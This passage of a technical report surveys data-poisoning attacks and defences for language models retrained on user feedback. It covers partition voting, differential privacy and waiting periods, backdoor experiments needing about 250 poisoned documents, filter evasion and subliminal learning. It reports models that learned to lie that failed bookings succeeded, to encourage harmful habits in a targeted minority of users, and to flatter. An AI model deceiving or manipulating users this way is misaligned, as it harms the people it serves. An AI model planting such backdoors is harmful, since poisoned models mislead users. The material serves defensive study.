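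The order of the steps matters when a team combines sampling with a cap. If it first caps each account at two events and then samples a tenth of the remaining events, each account gets 0.2 events into training on average, and the attacker needs about 1,250 accounts. If it samples first, an account that submits 50 poisoned events will usually have at least two in the sample, so the attacker needs only about 130 accounts.

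Random selection also removes useful rare data. If only ten events in the log show a certain bug or come from speakers of a certain dialect, there is a 35% chance that none of them is selected. The team could exempt rare categories from sampling, but an attacker could then put poisoned events in those categories, and all of them would be kept.

### Partition and vote

Training many models instead of one makes it possible to prove a limit on the attacker's influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into partitions, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a partition based only on its content, so adding or deleting one example can't move any others. Each added or deleted example therefore changes only one model's training data, and at most one vote on any input.

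If 101 models vote 70 to 31, an attacker who switches 19 votes only narrows the result to 51 to 50, but switching a 20th reverses it. In general, the answer is safe as long as the attacker changes no more models than half the vote gap between the top two answers, with a small adjustment for ties. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different partition.

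The proof assumes the worst case, including that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the proof also applies to backdoors, provided that the cue doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The last column below shows how many training images could be added or deleted with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

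| Test images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

With more models, an attacker must change more votes, but each model has less training data. On the photographs, the harm from having less data outweighed the benefit of more votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning is still within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if its conjecture holds and the models need as little data as possible to learn. Tighter analysis may reduce the number of models needed. Against attacks that change only labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtained stronger guarantees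 with fewer partitions by analysing how each model responds to changed labels, instead of assuming that one changed label is enough to control a model.

A retraining team could assign partitions by account, so each account affects at most one vote however many events it supplies. In the example above, the answer would then be safe against 19 malicious accounts. An attacker with 125 accounts spread at random would reach about 72 of the 101 models, which is too many for any guarantee. The attack might still fail, since each of those models would train on only three or four poisoned events.

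### Why voting is costly for language models

To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned events, a team needs at least 501 models that all agree, and it must run every one of them for each reply. Voting is also hard to apply to text, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Changing one token can therefore change everything that follows. Models that agree on the substance of a reply may also split their votes over how to begin it.

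Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change their choice.

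The 500 copies took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the copies could share the rest, made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples fell to 163.

Guarantees for ordinary chatbot replies were much weaker. Basic voting among 20 models trained on preference data guaranteed, on average, about the first six tokens of a reply against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker got further with a narrower guarantee that an attacker couldn't make the models continue a particular harmful reply. This held for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example, and for eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

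Voting was more effective in practice than these guarantees suggest. In one test, an attack built around the name "Tesla" poisoned 10% of the preference data. It succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against 20 voting models.

The proof requires that training on the same data always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. It also covers only the data that the team partitions, so if all the models start from the same poisoned base model, every vote may be affected. In a retraining loop, the models' replies become new training data, and a reply changed by an attack can enter any partition, including those that never received an event from the attacker.

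### Learning only which version won

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes BBoxER, a method that limits what training can take from each person. BBoxER makes small changes to a model, compares the resulting versions, and chooses the next changes using only the results of those comparisons. If users do the comparing, each person casts a vote, and nobody's text enters the training calculation.

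Suppose there are *b* rounds, each a majority vote between two versions, with *s* independent votes per round. An attacker can alter up to *m* votes in each round. The published theorem is

chance that the final model changes ≤ *b*(2*m* + 1)/√(2π*s*)

The attacker can change the winner of a round only if the honest vote is within *m* votes of a tie. At most 2*m* + 1 totals are that close, and each is unlikely when there are many votes. Adding up the risk over *b* rounds gives the bound.

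The published bound appears to be too small by a factor of two. The proof uses 1/√(2π*s*) as the highest probability of any single vote total when the vote is evenly balanced. For two fair coin flips, this gives 0.28, but the probability of exactly one head is 0.5. Using 2/√(2π*s*) instead corrects the error and doubles the bound.

With ten rounds of a million votes each and five altered votes per round, the corrected bound is 8.8%. With 250 altered votes per round, it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits anything. Adding rounds weakens the bound further. Over 150 rounds, a typical number in Labiad and colleagues' experiments, keeping the bound at 5% against 250 altered votes would take about 1.4 trillion votes per round.

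Their experiments showed that a model can learn this way. In one, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 54.4% to 60.0%. But the experiments used 7,473 training problems in place of voters. Over 150 rounds, even the published bound exceeds 100% for a single altered result, so the theorem offers no protection at that scale. The theorem also fails if users copy each other's votes or a few people cast most of them, because the votes are then no longer independent.

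### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to prevent a model from revealing whether it was trained on a particular person's data. User-level differential privacy requires that adding or removing all of one user's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes two ways to limit one user's influence when fine-tuning a language model. The team can cap the number of records per user and apply a method that protects individual records. A cap of 2 doubles ε and increases δ. Alternatively, the team can average each user's effect on the weights, limit the size of that effect and add random noise to every update.

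Differential privacy limits how much one user's data can change a trained model, so it also limits how much one attacker's data can change it. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to bound the effect of poisoning. Under ε-differential privacy, one attacker can multiply the probability of any given result by at most e^ε, and *k* attackers can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε).

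At ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.65 for five contributors and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 250. Suppose clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful behaviour. Ignoring δ, five attackers can raise that chance to at most 1.65 in a million. For 250 attackers, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so there is effectively no limit.

The allowance δ also grows with the number of contributors. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives it as δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for *k* contributors, or about 6.2δ for five. If δ is one in a million, the limit for five attackers rises from 1.65 to 7.8 in a million.

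User-level privacy is most useful against an attacker with few accounts. Five accounts count as five contributors even if each supplies 50 poisoned events. With a cap of two events per contributor, the attacker would need 125 accounts to supply the same 250 events, which raises the factor to about 270,000. The cap makes the attack harder, but with that many accounts the privacy guarantee adds almost no further protection.

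Xie and colleagues also calculate how many attackers a model's answer can withstand. If the average confidence over many possible training runs is 90% in one answer and 10% in the next, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten attackers can't change which answer has the higher average. But a company releases only one of those models, and that one may answer differently. Adding more noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate, which narrows the gap between the answers. This is why Xie and colleagues found that moderate privacy protected answers better than very strong privacy.

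Useful models often need a much larger ε than 0.1. Labiad and colleagues used ε = 8 for a comparison model, which gives a factor of about 3,000 for a single poisoned item. Limiting 250 contributors to a combined factor of 1.65 would require ε = 0.002 and far more noise. Retraining also weakens the guarantee, because a user whose data enters ten separate runs at ε = 0.1 may have a total ε of 1. The true risk may be lower than these limits suggest, since the attacks Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the theory allowed.

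### Waiting periods

An attacker can buy more accounts but can't submit events in the past. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore describe attacks by their timing and set no limit on the number of poisoned examples. They measure timing by "earliness", which is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and "duration", which is how long it lasted.

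Their defence trains one model for each period and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on a different month of data, and an attack began six months ago. Only the newest six models can be poisoned. If 13 of the 18 older models give one answer and five give another, the attacker can raise the second answer to at most 11 votes, so the first still wins.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the guarantee held for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the method required training only one new model a month.

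Training each model on several months of data weakens the guarantee against short attacks, because the same poison enters more models. If every model uses 12 months of data, a one-month attack can reach 12 of them. An attacker who submits poison steadily for two years can reach all 24 models, however many months of data each one uses.

The guarantee also fails if attackers can control the dates on their data. For example, someone could edit an old web page without changing its publication date. Using the time the pipeline first collected the current version, instead of the publication date, is safer.

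A waiting period is simpler than any of this. The team holds each event for, say, 30 days before training on it, and people may find signs of poisoning in that time. The company may ban the account, the owner of a stolen account may report the theft, other users may complain about a false claim, or a website may correct a page that an intruder altered. Wang and Feizi add that a delay lets detection methods work with more data. The delay alone guarantees nothing, since a poisoned event that nobody questions does the same harm after the wait.

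The pipeline should recheck accounts and sources just before training and remove any data that has since become suspect. If it copies events into a training set on the first day and never checks them again, banning an account on day 20 will not remove that account's events from the set.

Suppose the company bans 80% of an attacker's accounts within 30 days, and each account supplied the same number of events. If the attacker submits 250 poisoned events, 50 remain, so getting 250 into training takes about 1,250. In practice, accounts run by one person may share a payment card or network address, so the company may ban all of them or none. The waiting period would then stop some attacks completely and have no effect on others.

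Delay also slows attackers who learn from their results. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who can watch a model learn and adjust the poison can do much more damage than one who has to choose it all in advance. With weekly retraining and no delay, an attacker could try something new about 50 times a year. A 30-day waiting period reduces that to about ten, unless the attacker runs several trials at once.

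The delay also holds back corrections from honest contributors, so the model becomes more out of date. A team could reduce this problem by exempting long-established accounts, but attackers could then buy old accounts or create new ones and wait for them to qualify.

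## Experiments: changing a model through ordinary use and feedback

The earlier worked examples take their figure of 250 poisoned events from a single set of experiments. How many an attacker needs, and whether honest data outweighs them, depends on what the attacker can control and what they want the model to do. In the experiments that restrict the attacker most, the attacker can only type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

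### What a thumbs-up can teach

Hillel and colleagues studied that restricted attacker, who prompts the model to choose roughly at random between a truth and a falsehood, then rewards the falsehood. GPT-5 produced the falsehood in 43% of trials, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, did so in 47% and 68%.

Rating these replies can teach the model a fact because preference tuning raises the probability of a well-rated reply, whatever led the model to write it. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the model gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker gets the falsehood in a fraction *p* of attempts, and each thumbs-up then pushes the model toward it in proportion to 1 − *p*. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest when *p* is one half, and zero if the model never states the falsehood, because there is nothing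 to reward, or always states it, because the probability can't rise further.

Training on the attacker's odd prompt can do harm because it changes more than the reply to that prompt. The same weights produce the replies to every prompt, so a change that makes a sentence more likely in one context tends to make it more likely in similar ones, including when another user asks a plain question on the subject.

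In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B one pass of preference tuning with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned. They asked the model to choose between two statements about an invented animal, one of which treated the animal as real. Zephyr chose that statement 5% of the time before training. (One passage in the 2025 version gives 0.05%, apparently a misprint.) After training, it chose it 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. An attacker with direct access to the training data, who could pair the plain question with the falsehood, raised this to 97%. Scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, stayed near 60%, so a release check that relied on such tests would probably have approved the model.

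Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the attack took the model from firmly rejecting the falsehood to choosing it about as often as chance, or at most slightly more often.

False financial news was easier to plant, partly because Zephyr already chose the false headline 34% of the time. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, that rose to between 73% and 87%. When 1,000 poisoned ratings were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate was 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it was 73%. The poisoned share had fallen from 33% to 9%, but the increase over the baseline was still about three-quarters as large. The 2026 version of the paper gives the ratio for the 73% result as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings and a much more powerful attack, but 1,000 is the safer figure to rely on.

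Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so do little to cancel them. If that is right, honest ratings on the same subject should offer more protection. Many people ask chatbots about the stock market, and their ratings of accurate answers would counteract the false headline. There would be no such ratings for an invented animal, because nobody asks about one. The experiments did not compare honest ratings on the same subject with honest ratings on other subjects.

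The forced-choice test also makes the attack look stronger than it would to most users. When Zephyr answered in its own words, it still gave its original answers about the invented animal and the news, even with training sets of up to 5,000 examples and poisoned shares of up to 40%. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was a worrying exception, because with only 200 poisoned examples Zephyr left out a basic security check in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Much of what a real attacker might want, such as careless code or a preference for one company's products, is of the easier kind.

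In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Hillel and colleagues write that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO, but the DPO results are much weaker, at about 11% in the forced-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model, but the attack falls well short of 51% either way.

The honest users were also simulated. Their ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, so the model probably learned less from them than it would have from new ratings. The researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves and tested separately whether a user could get the model to produce such replies. At the rates they measured, collecting 200 such replies would take roughly 290 to 470 attempts. One person could do that in a few days, but a low cap per contributor would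 mean using many accounts.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker, who could put any text in the poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more data, as developers normally do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a cue phrase, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the cue. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the cue meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the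 training text for the standard 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest model, but this more than twentyfold difference hardly affected the result.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. For one test they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put the language switch into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The curve they fitted to these results was

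success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the poison count. On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number the attacker needs by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their data equally well, so the curve is no guide to datasets far outside that range.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. A developer could lower the learning rate as a defence, but the model would also learn more slowly from honest users.

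In another fine-tuning experiment, the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Varying the number of harmless examples in the training set from about 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Souly and colleagues also included harmful requests that the model should refuse, always in the same number as the poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data offers little protection, but it didn't test what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned examples.

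Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. A team could write such examples without knowing the cue, because they don't contain it, but would have to guess what the backdoor did. General clean data was far less efficient. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, their effect fell to nearly zero only after about 100,000 clean examples. If each retraining run continues from the previous weights, a backdoor might therefore fade after the attacker stops adding poisoned data, but it could affect users for many releases first.

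These backdoors were also easy to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on hidden weaknesses in AI agents, objects that producing gibberish is very different from following a complex policy for stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues themselves write that more complex behaviours may require more data. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a basic language model into a chatbot.

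The figure of 250 is reasonable for a worked example but would be a poor safety threshold, because the insecure-code attack took 200 ratings, while 5,000 were barely enough to make Zephyr describe an invented animal in its own words.

### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack stronger, which would not happen if only the number of poisoned examples mattered. In the main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and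 none of the others.

Extra training time did not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Adding more poisoned lists also had little effect, as the rate was at most 4% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

The same thing happened in three other experiments. One used outdated bird names to make a model write like someone from the 19th century. Another paired examples of cheating on tasks with an instruction that asked for the cheating, then tested whether the model became harmful in other ways under that instruction. The last used a white patch as the cue for a small image classifier.

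| Behaviour when the cue was present | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| Writing in a 19th-century style | 8% | 72% |
| Giving harmful replies | 7% | 16% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 10% | 61% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael) always occur together, and training tends to link the hidden trait to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the cue is

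1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to change what the model does with the task and with the cue, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With 100 poisoned examples and the same matched data, the figure is only 6%.

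The experiments roughly followed this pattern. General instruction data had no effect on the German or bird-name results when it replaced the matched data, and with 100,000 clean lists the attack still needed about 500 poisoned ones. The models were small and the researchers constructed the poison, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident or in larger systems. But the results undermine the obvious precaution of training a test model on a suspicious batch alone and approving the batch if nothing bad happens. These backdoors appeared when the training data also contained similar clean examples, and a production log is full of similar events from honest users. The test model should therefore train on the suspicious batch together with the rest of the data.

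The poisoned share still matters for other kinds of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was approximately *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results, so diluting the poison with clean data reduces this kind of general damage. A standard smooth model of training predicts *a* = 2, which would mean that halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. The fitted values of *a* were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so a developer can't safely use a value fitted to someone else's model.

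The evidence on preference data is more mixed than Hillel and colleagues' results suggest. As Clarke and colleagues note, Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a universal backdoor, one that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr's method used a separate reward model, which has to learn the backdoor before it can pass it on to the chatbot. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, flipping 5% of preference pairs also had little effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. Training a reward model first may therefore give some protection that tuning directly on thumbs-up data lacks, though nobody has compared the two using the same attack and data.

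### Harm from users who aren't attacking

A feedback loop can also teach a model to manipulate people without anybody intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Others were trying to book a trip with a tool that returned an error they couldn't see, and they tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error.

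The model began with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. In the next experiment, only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user. Good feedback from the other 98% did not protect the 2%, because the model could earn high ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

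Williams and colleagues tried two mitigations:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data in each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering with another model.** GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to notice.

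Even after filtering, enough borderline conversations remained in some settings for models to learn the harmful behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models, and they showed none when 2% of users were affected.

The main weakness of this work is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and told the simulated users how to respond. They also describe one scenario as unrealistic. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, if such a group exists and the model can recognise it. The experiments didn't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour.

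In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with simulated users who described personal problems, and varied only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

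For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model became three to four points more likely to tell a poster who was at fault that they weren't. With no such users, that rate stayed at its original level of about 34%. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong helped at-fault posters only slightly. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

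When the simulated users stated what they wanted during training, the model behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. This suggests that when the model can't tell the users apart, training settles on a compromise, so honest feedback dilutes bad feedback and the size of the harm depends on each group's share. If the model can identify the group, it can learn to treat each group differently. Personalisation features that remember a user's history could therefore remove this protection, which developers may not know they have.

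Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had released after similar training. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their original versions to side with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. These models differed from their originals in several ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. As in the earlier work, standard benchmarks for flattery did not detect the change.

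*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about thumbs-up data from a production chatbot. It describes a model that predicted which replies would get a thumbs-up. The predictor's scores agreed well with those of the team's main reward model, but it proved unsuitable as a direct reward. Users rarely rated useful clarifying questions and waited for the final answer instead, so the predictor favoured long replies over questions. They also gave many ratings at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, much as Meta's users did with hearts. After a failed release, the team stopped training directly on the predicted ratings and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. User feedback still influences the model, but the other scores limit its effect.

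### Dilution in a provider's own pipeline

The experiments give developers little reason to rely on a large volume of clean data to protect against a backdoor, or against a false claim that honest users rarely discuss. Volume is more useful against general damage to quality and against the preferences of users whom the model can't identify. Honest ratings probably help against a false claim on a popular subject, but the experiments haven't measured how much.

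None of these controlled experiments used live feedback from a commercial product. The closest was Souly and colleagues' use of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the whole dataset. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

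The unpublished details could make the attack much more or much less effective. Training on a small random subset of ratings would force an attacker to submit many more ratings, but prioritizing rare subjects could undo that protection. A low learning rate, a separate reward model or a final round of safety training could each defeat an attack that worked on Zephyr. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the attack.

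A provider can measure its own exposure by writing ratings that favour a harmless invented fact, adding 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 of them to separate copies of its production log, and running its usual selection, training and release tests on each copy. The ordinary data should stay in place, since Clarke and colleagues' results show that poison can look harmless when that data is missing. The provider should also test a harmless preference, such as one for either of two equally good coding styles, because Zephyr learned insecure coding from far fewer examples than it needed to learn to repeat an invented fact.

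## Experiments: whether filters find poisoned data

Since even a large volume of clean data may not prevent a backdoor, developers usually try to remove poisoned events before training. A filter is a program that reads every event in a batch and discards or rewrites some of them. Its value depends on whether it can tell poisoned events from clean ones and on how much clean data it discards.

### How filters decide

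Duplicate and similarity checks measure how similar events are, for instance by comparing their word counts, and keep one event from each group of close matches. They require no trusted data. They catch an attacker who submits the same conversation 250 times, and a software fault that logs every click twice. They can also discard legitimate events, because thousands of people ask chatbots nearly the same question.

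Outlier detection rests on the opposite idea, that poisoned events look unlike the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of scoring how unusual an example is:

- its distance from the average example with the same label
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the averages of the two labels
- how badly a model trained on the whole dataset fits it
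- how much of it lies outside the main patterns of variation in the data
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

The filter then removes the highest-scoring examples, 5% of each class in the tests. It needs no trusted data, but it estimates what is normal from a batch that may already contain poison. At the 5% rate, it would discard 50,000 events from a batch of one million production events, even without an attack. Many of those will be unusual for legitimate reasons, such as new slang or a rare language.

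Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) filters events by their effect on a model rather than by their appearance. The team trains a small model with and without the event, compares the two on a test set, and rejects the event if it makes the model clearly worse. This requires trusted, correctly labelled examples for both training and testing.

A model judge is a language model that reads each event and decides whether it looks poisoned. It needs no trusted dataset, but the attacker must not have influenced it, and it works best with a description of the attack. Paraphrasing also relies on an uncompromised model, which rewrites every reply to try to remove hidden signals in the wording. It doesn't remove false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them. In preference tuning, it also means the model trains on replies that no user rated.

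Tracing starts from bad behaviour in a trained model and works back to the examples that contributed most to it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, DUTI, which looks for the training examples with the greatest influence on errors in a small trusted set. The trusted set has to include cases where the model goes wrong, so tracing is more useful for cleaning up after someone has noticed a problem than for approving a batch in advance.

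### From spam filters to attackers who adapt

Nelson and colleagues got an impressive early result with RONI against the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. For each suspect email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the original mail, trained the filter with and without the suspect, and repeated this five times. On average, a dictionary email caused at least 6.8 more errors on the roughly 25 legitimate test messages, while ordinary spam never caused more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two values caught every attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

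This test was easy because the attack emails were very large and each made up almost 5% of a 21-message training set. RONI failed completely against the focused attack, which harms one future email that isn't in the test set. It would miss a backdoor for the same reason, unless the test set included the cue. RONI also takes too much computation to run on every event, since five training runs per event would mean five million runs for a batch of a million. A team could instead test all the data from one supplier at once, preferably mixed with the team's usual data, since some backdoors appear only in the mixture.

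Outlier filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so the researchers designed new attacks to evade them. Adding 3% poisoned data, or about 124 emails, raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. The same percentage of poisoned data raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%. Both increases occurred whichever of the five filters the defender used.

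The attacks worked partly by bunching poisoned examples together. An example surrounded by near-copies has close neighbours, so a filter that looks for isolated examples doesn't flag it. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching doesn't weaken the attack for simple two-class models of this kind, because two distinct examples, one for each class and repeated as needed, can have the same effect as any varied set of the same size. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy. Bunching doesn't help against filters that measure distance from a class average, because 3% of the data can't move the average far. Against those filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples within the permitted distance.

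Koh and colleagues gave their attacker generous advantages, including full knowledge of the training data, test data and training method. When the defender's training method differed from what the attacker expected, the filter that drops badly fitted examples greatly reduced the damage. Attacks that changed only labels were also much weaker, which is somewhat reassuring for thumbs-up data, where users control the rating but not the reply. The experiments used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a chatbot, and a person might have recognised some of the poisoned emails as gibberish. The 2018 work is still useful mainly for its method of testing filters against attackers who plan around them, because a filter's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop more careful ones.

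Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that predict quantities, even though their attacker didn't know which filter the defender used. Filtering sometimes left the model worse than no filtering. Most of the filters also required an estimate of the share of poisoned data, which a real team wouldn't have. But examples made to evade the filters each did less harm, so the attacker needed more of them. A filter that catches nothing may therefore still make an attack harder, especially alongside a contributor cap.

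Teams can also check whether a batch has the usual mix of topics, ratings and languages, but this check misses poisoning that changes only how often features occur together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 events mention a certain product, 500 have a thumbs-up, and 250 have both. An attacker could raise the number with both to 350 while leaving each total at 500, which would raise the product's approval rate from 50% to 70%. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, proved that such changes are possible and used them to link features in the output of image generators. A defender could check pairs of features as well, but 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and the attacker could use a combination of three features instead.

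### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters depend on the poisoned data containing detectable signs, even if those signs show only in combination. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which makes filtering much harder. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a "student" model trained on lists of numbers from a "teacher" instructed to love owls often comes to favour owls too. The German-speaking model in Clarke and colleagues' experiment learned its habit in the same way.

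*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why this can happen when both models start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher's bias moved its weights a distance ε in some direction *u*, where *u* has length 1. Training on the teacher's output then moves the student by a small step *d*. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖*d*‖² − 2ε(*d*·*u*)

If *d* points even partly in the direction of *u*, the second term outweighs the first for a small enough step. The student then moves towards the biased teacher, even though the task in the data is unrelated to the bias.

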